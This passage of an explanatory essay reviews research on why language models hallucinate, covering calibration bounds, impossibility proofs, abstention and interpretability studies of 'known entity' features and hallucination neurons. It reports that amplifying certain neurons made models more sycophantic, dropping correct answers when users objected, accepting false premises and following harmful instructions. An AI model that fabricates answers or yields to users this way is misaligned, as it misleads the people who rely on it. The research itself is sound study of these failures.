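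Some weaknesses in current models can also be fixed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as four chunks, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the counting mistake comes from how a model handles the question, and better models can avoid it. Reasoning cannot produce a birthday that appears nowhere in the data.

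### A test with films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models so small that they could control all the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before. The facts were film records with six fields: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more. A record that listed Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*, for instance, would count as a hallucination.

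Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often the records repeated. The hallucination rate, here the share of generated records that were false, rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it is not a precise check, because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and Miao and Kearns chose to test only its direction.

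They then further trained four small Transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Models trained on data with more singletons again hallucinated more. Next, they deliberately miscalibrated the models. On one data set, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct factual questions stayed roughly level, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

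Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model overconfident about some true facts, so it writes about them more often and guesses less. They acknowledge that the model may also bring up the repeated facts where nobody asked for them.

In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training instead increased the hallucination rate. Only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration therefore does not reduce hallucination by itself, because its effect depends on which outputs become more probable. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which are Kalai's and Vempala's initials and affiliations. That does not invalidate the results, but it makes the article a weaker independent check on their theory.

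*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these simulations as support for the theory and infers from it that researchers can estimate how often a well-calibrated model will hallucinate by counting rare facts in its training data. The simulations support that idea for small models and simple facts, but they don't include pretraining on much of the web or the wide range of questions people ask chatbots.

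### "Only for base models"

The theory gives DeLong less support than the paper's title suggests. It does not depend on Transformers or on writing one token at a time. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A system that composed entire documents at once would therefore be subject to the same bound if its developers fitted it to the same text. Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate token by token may describe a separate problem, but the proof does not rely on it.

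A world model would not help with these particular errors either. If developers trained it to reproduce the statistics of human writing, it would still have to spread probability over birthdays it had never seen. The errors come from the goal of matching those statistics, and post-training can replace that goal.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample to general inevitability is a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a table of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The table, which Marcus could point out is a database, would not be enough by itself, because the system would still invent answers to most questions if it did not abstain.

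By the same theorem, a language model that never errs on facts it could not have learned must be badly calibrated. A model that writes "I don't know" for the 200 birthdays it lacks is miscalibrated only in the sense that its output no longer matches the statistics of human writing. A model that always writes "15 June" for those 200 people has the same δ of 20%, but nearly all of those answers are wrong. Post-training therefore has to move the probability to abstentions, because miscalibration alone does not prevent errors.

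*Innovation* (2026) identifies the weakest condition that implies hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework, and calls it innovation. Researchers can estimate innovation directly, whereas they have to approximate both miscalibration and the share of unseen facts. The result extends the theory beyond calibrated models, but the framework still treats truth as a fixed list of statements and does not account for what they mean.

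Some press coverage dropped the qualification about base models. Ha (2025) reported in a TechCrunch article, *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, that OpenAI acknowledged hallucination as a challenge that "will never be completely eliminated". Kalai and colleagues reject that view in their plain-language companion's list of misconceptions, because a model can abstain. But they also call hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models" and predict that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. A reader who assumes that a model gives a false answer whenever it can't give a correct one would conclude that hallucination is permanent.

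The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* probably encouraged the same reading, since few readers would know that "calibrated" excludes many finished assistants. The *Nature* version is clearer. It describes hallucination as a result of training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", and says it persists after post-training partly because tests reward guessing.

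### The price of saying only valid things

A model that abstains avoids errors by leaving things out. Another line of theory studies how much a system must leave out to guarantee that everything it writes is valid. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models the problem as a game. An adversary chooses a secret language, meaning any set of strings, from a known and possibly infinite list of languages, then reveals its strings one at a time. The player wins if, after some point, it produces only new strings from that language.

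E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that the player often cannot work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can still always win, as long as the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list. This means a system can eventually stop making errors without ever identifying the full set of valid statements.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the method, in which the player keeps moving to smaller languages that still fit the evidence. Suppose the adversary has revealed 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the candidates include all whole numbers, the even numbers and the powers of two. The player picks the powers of two and writes 32. If the secret language is the even numbers, 32 is still valid because it is even. If the adversary then reveals 6, the player drops the powers of two and looks for another small candidate that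 fits. Eventually the player's candidates include the secret language, and every smaller candidate within it contains only valid strings.

The drawback is that the player may produce only a tiny part of the language. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed it in their method but, according to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), left open whether it was necessary.

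Kalavasis and colleagues took up that question in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). They say a system has breadth if, given enough training examples, it will almost certainly be able to produce every valid string it has not seen. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits them with settling the question for a large family of language models. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

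Breadth in this sense is an extreme demand on a chatbot, which would have to be able to state every true birthday, including those nobody ever wrote down, and no false ones. An assistant that answers the questions it can and abstains on the rest gives up breadth, but its users lose only answers it could not have given reliably. The proof therefore rules out a system that can say everything true and nothing false, but it sets no minimum error rate for one that may decline to answer.

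Later work replaces this all-or-nothing standard with density, a measure of how much of the language a system covers. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how broadly a system can generate while still guaranteeing that its output eventually becomes valid. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for some collections of languages, allowing a higher rate of hallucination does not increase breadth. Whether it does for other collections is an open question.

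## Do the impossibility proofs apply to real systems?

The lower bound for base models depends on their training goal, which post-training can change. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that every language model must hallucinate, however it is trained and whatever its architecture, data or prompts. Their proof comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems computer programs can and cannot solve.

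### A truth built to contradict every model

Truth is hard to define in the real world, so Xu and colleagues work in what they call a formal world. It consists of every finite string of text, each treated as a question, and a function f that gives the one correct answer to every question. A language model, h, is also a function from questions to answers. It must be computable, meaning that a program can produce each answer in a finite number of steps, and they treat all real models as computable. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

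This definition is much broader than the usual one. A correct answer in different words counts as a hallucination, and so does gibberish. A model counts as hallucinating if even one of its answers to infinitely many questions is a mismatch.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three yes-or-no questions.

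| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth, f | no | no | yes |

We construct f by going down the diagonal and reversing each answer in bold. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The method also works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. Xu and colleagues point out that one such list contains all current language models, at every stage of their training.

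One error per model might not matter, so a stronger version of the proof sets the correct answer to question n to differ from the answers of models 1 to n. This is always possible when answers can be any text. Model 1 then gets every question wrong, model 2 gets every question wrong from the second onwards, and each later model likewise makes infinitely many errors.

This f need not match the facts. If question 1 is whether 1 + 1 = 2 and model 1 answers yes, the "true" answer is no. Bowen Xu, who was not involved in the earlier paper, illustrates the problem with an imaginary tester in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). The tester asks a model for 1 + 1 and, when it answers 2, insists that the answer is 3. After the model is retrained to answer 3, the tester insists on 4. No model could satisfy this tester, but failing to do so is not a defect in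 the model.

The theorem therefore shows that for any such list of models there is some world in which they all go wrong, but not that this world is ours. Xu and colleagues try to extend the result to our world by saying that the formal world is part of the real one, but most formal worlds look nothing like the real one. They also prove that if a program can list all the candidates for f, some model can learn the right one perfectly from a finite number of examples. It can, for instance, go down the list and adopt the first candidate that fits every example so far. The impossibility result holds only when f may be any computable function, because no program can list all of those.

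### Questions that programs cannot answer

A better argument for inevitability uses questions whose answers are fixed by mathematics rather than by an opponent. One example from Xu and colleagues is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. This takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so any model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. Another is Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. The time needed to decide whether such a statement is true grows as an exponential of an exponential of the statement's length.

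Xu and colleagues tried the listing task on models available by May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 64 six-letter strings made from a and b, but failed all three attempts at the 128 seven-letter strings. They present this as confirmation of the theorem. But the full seven-letter list is only 896 characters long, and the same model managed the 243 five-letter strings made from a, b and c, which take up 1,215 characters. It then failed the identical task with x, y and z. A limit on computing time can't explain why the choice of letters made a difference, so the experiment is evidence of a weakness in that model and has very little bearing on the theorem.

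*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) relies on problems that no program can solve in any amount of time. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. A model that must answer yes or no to every question about halting will therefore get some wrong, and the right answers are facts about real programs.

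Banerjee and colleagues conclude from this and related results, including Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, that hallucination has a non-zero probability at every stage from compiling training data to generating text. They say that no improvement in architecture, data or fact-checking can eliminate it.

The conclusion doesn't follow for ordinary facts. One of the paper's examples is a model that dates Neil Armstrong's moonwalk to 1959 instead of 1969. Turing's result rules out a method that can correctly tell whether any given program halts, but many individual programs are easy to judge, and looking up the date of a moonwalk doesn't involve the halting problem. The paper's definition of hallucination also includes an answer that mentions only one cause of the First World War, which is incomplete but not false. A non-zero probability of hallucination could be one in a trillion, which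 would hardly justify the second half of the paper's title.

### Databases have the same limit

If these proofs count against language models, they count equally against the systems critics would replace them with. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, notes that the arguments use only a system's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the system is neural, symbolic, rule-based or a hybrid. A database with a world model attached would also be wrong about some programs if it had to answer yes or no to every question about halting. A symbolic program also needs at least 2ⁿ steps to write out 2ⁿ strings. DeLong and Marcus may be right that a different architecture would do better, but they need other evidence.

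Xu and colleagues seem to disagree. They say their theorem about individual models does not apply to a model that uses a database or a search engine, because such a model learns about f from something other than training examples. They consider these aids promising but leave open whether the aids will scale to real tasks.

The exemption comes from the extra information, whatever format the developers store it in. In the diagonal proof, the opponent looks at the system first and then chooses the truth. If the developers can load true answers into a database, those answers are already settled and the opponent can't change them. But once the database is filled, it and the model form one computable system, and the opponent can construct a truth that agrees with every record and contradicts the system somewhere else.

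### What "I don't know" does to the proofs

Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a simple system, a lookup table with a calculator. As long as the table is correct, the system never asserts anything false, because it abstains on questions such as when Kalai was born or whether a program halts.

A model that answers "I don't know" still hallucinates by Xu and colleagues' definition, and it does so on infinitely many questions. The function f gives an answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, and "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from that answer. Bowen Xu objects that an admission of ignorance should not simply count as a wrong answer.

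Xu and colleagues discuss abstention in a side note. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they allow a model to decline any number of questions. But they say a useful model must eventually answer a question that was not in its training data. The diagonal method can then construct an f that makes this answer wrong, so the model will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is a weak conclusion, because it also applies to the calculator. The calculator can work out that 14159 + 26535 = 40694 without having seen the sum before, and it is wrong only in formal worlds where the sum is a different number.

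The counterexample therefore refutes the popular reading of the theorem, that any computer system must sometimes state falsehoods. It doesn't show that a system can answer most of what people ask without stating falsehoods, since a table and a calculator can answer only a small part of it. If a system may abstain, the mathematical question becomes how much it can answer without ever being wrong.

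Imamura works this out for formal mathematics. A theory of arithmetic with fixed axioms can prove some statements and refute others, and by Gödel's theorem there are some it can neither prove nor refute. Imamura shows that no program can always give a response while saying yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. If such a program existed, the statements it said yes to would form a set containing everything provable and nothing refutable, and a program could check whether any given statement belonged to that set. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists.

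A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms do settle. A program could avoid this by searching through all possible proofs until it found a proof or a refutation, but it would search forever on the undecidable statements, and no program can determine in every case when to stop searching.

Imamura does not claim to prove a new theorem in computability or to estimate how often real models err. The limit disappears in simpler domains such as Presburger arithmetic, where an algorithm can settle every statement correctly, if slowly. Xu and colleagues list it among the problems that cause hallucination, but a program that ran this algorithm and reported when it ran out of time would never give a wrong answer.

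### Infinitely many errors that almost nobody meets

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) wrote *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* partly in response to how widely these results had been repeated. An online encyclopedia cited them as a fundamental limitation, and one journalist wrote that hallucinations "can't be stopped". Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal proof and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every possible model errs infinitely often, but they deny that it explains any failure users see.

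An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose question 1 makes up half of everything users ask, question 2 a quarter, question 3 an eighth, and so on without end. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users will see one only about once in a million questions.

So they measure the probability that a question gets an unacceptable answer, allowing each question several acceptable ones. They prove that there is a training method that can bring this probability as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The method needs enough training data, the training questions must be a random sample of the questions users will ask, and every training answer must be acceptable. To know in advance how much data is enough, developers also need some information about how long questions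 are, for example that at least 99.5% have no more than 20 characters.

The proof uses a program that Suzuki and colleagues call a rote memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer when asked one of those questions and a blank otherwise. This works because we can choose a length that few questions exceed. There are only finitely many strings up to that length, so a big enough sample will almost certainly contain all the ones that people ask at all often. The memorizer gets those right, and the remaining questions, which are long or very rare, together have a small probability.

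A "big enough" training set would be enormous, however. Suppose that questions use only the 26 letters and a space, that 99.5% have at most 20 characters, and that the developers want to be 99% sure that the error probability is below 1%. They would then need about 10³⁴ examples, according to the formula in the proof. Language models train on trillions of tokens, closer to 10¹³. This also greatly weakens another of Bowen Xu's objections to the diagonal proof, that real inputs have a maximum length and so a training set could in theory contain them all.

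Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the rote memorizer. They say real models need far less data because language has regularities that a model can exploit, but they also prove that without such regularities no method can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. Birthdays lack these regularities, so a model still needs to have seen the answer.

The assumption about length is the easiest to satisfy, since the operator of a chatbot can measure the questions it receives. The conditions on the data are much less realistic. The web contains errors, people's questions change, and so do some of the answers, which the theorem treats as fixed. Suzuki and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that every training answer is acceptable, although they say it would be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.

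The theorem counts blank answers as hallucinations. The rote memorizer in its proof is a lookup table, and if its data are correct, it never writes a false answer, whether it has seen one example or 10³⁴. More data reduces the share of questions it leaves unanswered. The theorem is a good rebuttal to the diagonal argument, which also counts blanks as errors, but it offers little evidence that a model that guesses will rarely fabricate.

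*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* distinguishes the number of errors from their rate in the game where a player must produce valid strings from a secret language. It shows that hallucination can be "inevitable" at very different rates. For at least one collection of languages, the player can never stop making errors for good, but can make their share of the output shrink to zero. For another, no strategy can guarantee an error rate below 100%.

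### The next case may be different

Xu and colleagues can fairly reply that they never set out to estimate a rate. They ask whether training can remove every error, and they distinguish this from whether it can achieve a low error rate in a reasonable time. They say they are optimistic that hallucination can become less severe in many applications, but they rule out a guarantee that training will remove every error. They infer that a language model without external aids or human control should not make safety-critical decisions automatically, and that a model can't eliminate its own errors by checking its own work. They also call for research and regulation to keep models within safe limits, as Cossio later does.

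The strongest argument for impossibility is that any finite set of training examples is compatible with many possible worlds, which agree on all the examples but disagree about the next question. The examples alone don't determine which of these worlds is ours. Because the training data is the same in all of them, the model gives the same answer in all of them, and unless it abstains, it must be wrong in some. This argument doesn't require a truth designed to contradict the model.

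Bowen Xu bases his own argument that hallucination is inevitable on this old problem of induction. He retells Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until the farmer kills it. Suzuki and colleagues assume that future questions resemble the training data, which Xu calls the Closed World assumption. He thinks a generally intelligent system has to work under an Open World assumption instead, in which new tasks keep arriving and the future may not match the past.

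He then sorts errors by their cause. Some answers were once right but are now out of date, and he does not count these as hallucinations. Others contradict the training data, and developers can in principle correct all of those because the data are finite. The errors he considers inevitable are false generalizations, in which a model extends a pattern to a new case where it does not hold. He rejects abstention as a complete cure because we don't want a machine that can only repeat its records. A machine told that 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x ought to work out 1 × 2. A second model trained to catch the first one's errors would not solve the problem either, since it would have to generalize too.

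This is a sound argument against guarantees, and as he says, it applies to people as well. It also applies to a symbolic reasoner whenever that reasoner goes beyond what its records logically imply. But it doesn't cover the most typical hallucinations. He describes false generalization as missing an answer that a person could have inferred, and nobody can infer Kalai's birthday from other people's. A model that abstains there gives up no useful generalization, so the open world does not force it to invent a date. Where a model does have to generalize, it can hedge, and a hedged wrong answer is not a hallucination in the usual sense. However, Russell's turkey had no idea how likely the pattern was to break, and a model needs some idea of that to hedge well.

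*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* formalizes the point about error-catching models. It proves that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to identifying which language the correct statements come from, a task that Gold and Angluin had shown to be difficult. A detector that learns only from correct statements therefore fails for most collections of languages. If developers also give the detector statements that people have labelled as false, it has to learn a yes-or-no function from examples. By Xu and colleagues' positive theorem, this is possible whenever a program can list the candidate functions.

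### A limit on memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, start from the fact that every real network has limited memory. They treat remembering facts as the task of telling true statements from a far larger number of plausible false ones. Programmers can use a Bloom filter for this kind of task. It checks whether an item is on a list and takes much less space than the list itself, but it sometimes accepts an item that isn't on the list.

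Guo and Li prove that something similar happens in an idealized model of a network that has to store facts with no pattern. When memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to give high confidence to some false statements rather than to abstain or forget some of the facts. This holds even with optimal training and perfect data. They report that experiments on synthetic and real data support the theory.

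This proof is more relevant to real systems than the diagonal ones because it doesn't require unsolvable problems or a truth chosen to defeat the model. It also offers an explanation for confident errors about facts that were in the training data, which the singleton theorem does not cover. But it describes the most efficient use of memory, and developers may prefer a less efficient one, such as a network that stores fewer facts and abstains on the others. A database can avoid the problem by keeping every record in full, which takes more space. That gives Marcus a better argument for databases than the diagonal proofs do, although the argument is about storage capacity and would apply equally to a larger network.

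## Can a network without a database tell what it knows?

Guo and Li's proof is about how many facts a network can hold, but Marcus objects to the way it holds any of them. One of his examples is a list of summer books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, in which the authors were real but many of the titles were made up. He argues that a system with a table of authors and their books, which is easy to get from the Library of Congress or Amazon, would not have this problem. In a chatbot, he says, hallucinations are "always a risk".

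A librarian can correct such a table one entry at a time, and each entry can record its source, such as the catalogue it came from. The table can also give a definite "not found", because a search for an invented title returns nothing. But the table can still return a wrong entry, and a search for a real novel that nobody has entered yet also returns nothing.

For hallucination, the most important case is a search that finds nothing. If a network's internal activity differs reliably when the network lacks a fact, developers could use that difference as a "not found" signal, even though the network doesn't store facts in rows and columns.

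### How a network stores a fact

A network stores its lasting knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When it processes a prompt, it combines the weights with the text, layer by layer, to compute temporary numbers, called activations, for each token. Nobody assigns individual weights to specific facts, so researchers have to find out by experiment how a name in the prompt leads to a birthplace in the answer.

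Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They ran a model on a prompt about a song it knew and on a similar prompt about a song it didn't. Then they copied activations from one place in the first run into the second and measured how far the prediction moved towards the right answer. They found that the early layers gather the parts of a name at the name's last token. In later layers, attention heads, which carry information between tokens, extract the relevant attribute and move it to the end of the prompt, where the network predicts the answer. Other researchers had found a similar route in earlier models.

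This is a little like a lookup with the name as the key, and researchers have tried to edit facts in place. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related technique to trace facts to the middle layers of a GPT model, then changed weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Peter Hase and colleagues later found that the layer where such a test locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. Edits also often fail to carry over to other facts that follow from the new one. Another proposal was that a few "knowledge neurons" hold each fact. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work questions whether experiments on those neurons pinpoint the knowledge or act on something more diffuse.

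Marcus is therefore right that a network has no row for Harry Shearer that anyone could look up. An engineer who changes his nationality in the weights, unlike one who corrects it in a database, has to test what else has changed. But a network might still contain a sign that it has a fact, even if nobody can find the fact or edit it without changing something else.

### Asking a model about its own answers

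Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two ways of getting Anthropic's models of the time to judge themselves. In one, the researchers ask a model a question, then show it its answer and ask whether that answer is true or false. They use the probability the model gives to "true" as a measure of its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this measure is poorly calibrated and tends to stay near 50%. Including 20 worked examples improves it, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helps. Answers that the largest model, with 52 billion weights, rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

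In the other method, the model judges whether it can answer a question correctly before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. For a question it got right 20 times, they added 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They then trained the model, with a small extra output attached, to predict the label from the question alone.

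They scored the predictions with AUROC, a standard measure for detectors of this kind. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen question it can't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The results for the largest model were as follows.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
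|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic and weakly to the other tasks. Confidence scores can also be in the right order while the percentages are inaccurate. On new tasks the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident, and on the story task it gave low confidence to nearly everything.

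The model might have learned which questions are hard for anyone, rather than which ones it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests limited self-knowledge. Although the training had used questions without documents, confidence also rose when they added a relevant source document to a trivia question, which a fixed list of hard topics could not explain.

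A model can answer correctly without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number from that range at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

### Ten answers to one question

Marcus complains that a chatbot may call Shearer British one day and American the next. Such inconsistency suggests that something is wrong, and a user can notice it without access to the network's internals. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a detector based on this inconsistency.

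One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which is a cancer drug. A model sometimes gives the correct answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. Suppose we ask ten times and get G12C six times, G12D three times and some unrelated protein once. (These counts are invented for illustration.) The wording will vary, so another language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "It targets KRAS G12C" and "The target is KRAS G12C" therefore count as one meaning. The semantic entropy is

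SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Here that gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten answers meant the same, the entropy would be zero. If they all meant different things, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer can set a threshold above which the system abstains, warns the user or searches for a source.

Without the grouping step, the program would compare only the words, so ten differently worded versions of the right answer would score 2.30 and the system would reject a fact that the model had. But the step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

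They tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, from trivia to school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy based on wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the network's activations scored 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question that were missing from its training. Semantic entropy doesn't need this training. But a score of 0.790 means that if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the method rates the wrong one as safer about a fifth of the time.

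Longer texts are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer them from scratch. Disagreement among the answers was a better sign that a claim was false than GPT-4's own judgement of whether the claim was likely to be true.

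This is self-knowledge only in a limited sense. The spread of possible answers is a property of the model, but an ordinary chat produces one answer, and the method doesn't make the model use the other nine. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but that the models "don't know they know" it.

### Familiar names

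A signal inside the network would remove the need to sample ten answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one by asking Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's activations into "features", many of which a person can interpret.

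Across all four kinds of subject, one feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these features affect what the model writes, Ferrando and colleagues amplified them in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model while it answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. With the unknown-name feature amplified, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that the network could no longer produce that feature, it declined much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they amplified the known-name feature. The changes were about twice the size of the normal activity at that point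 in the network, and the effects were weaker in larger models. The experiment therefore shows that the features can control refusals, but it is less informative about how much they do so in normal use.

The tool used to find these features had been trained on the base model. So the network had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, before anyone trained it to decline to answer. Text prediction therefore provides part of what a developer needs to prevent fabrications, even though it also produces them.

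In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When that model acts as an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features switch off the default and it answers basketball. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't switch off the default, so the model responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him. But when the researchers used the same network to continue plain text, without the chat format, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. They could also make the assistant name a seemingly random sport by activating the known-answer features.

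The default refusal can switch off by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name any with confidence. The familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the Anthropic team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had apparently treated recognizing the name as having the answer. A database would have found Karpathy's row and reported that the paper wasn't in it.

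This may explain some of the invented references that Kalai and colleagues' count of rare facts does not. But it is a partial account of one model. The Anthropic researchers had to intervene strongly, and amplifying the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal that is not limited to names. Among the questions that a small Gemma chat model answered, one feature predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". This fits Alexander's view that a model can represent that its guess is unlikely to be right. But *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* cites no study for its stronger claim that features related to deception become active during a hallucination, and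 a feature for missing information is not evidence of deception.

### Neurons that predict a fabrication

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for the signal in individual neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly, with a penalty that made it use as few neurons as possible. For each of six open models, the classifier used fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

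For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 84% of the time on trivia, 72% on biomedical questions and 96% on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist. Classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons were right 65%, 62% and 58% of the time. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right only 43% of the time on questions about invented things, compared with 51% using random neurons.

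Gao and colleagues then amplified the chosen neurons. The models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons reflect a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that fabrication is one result. That would fit the case of Marcus's pet chicken, since the user had asked for a biography that mentioned a pet.

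Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two models with 4 billion weights each, and the detection still worked under stricter tests. In Gemma 3 4B, four to ten neurons out of 348,160 were enough for an AUROC of about 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions that people had typed into Google. The team made the task easier by removing borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

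The particular neurons mattered less. Of 22 neurons examined, 19 were closely correlated with others that the classifier had not picked, and resampling the training data often led the classifier to choose a different set. Turning the chosen neurons off reduced accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant change. Part of that drop could come from more refusals, because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and a developer can't remove hallucination by switching off a few of them.

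### New subjects, learned errors and unused signals

Detectors often fail on subjects they were not trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested neuron-based classifiers across six fields and five models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Their average AUROC was 0.783 in the field they were trained on but 0.563 in a different one, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Classifiers trained on law worked partly on science, and vice versa, but some other pairs scored below chance, meaning the classifiers tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. Cavus and colleagues found that every transfer they tried worked to some degree, but all three of their data sets consisted of short factual questions, so a law firm can't assume that a detector trained on trivia will catch an invented court case.

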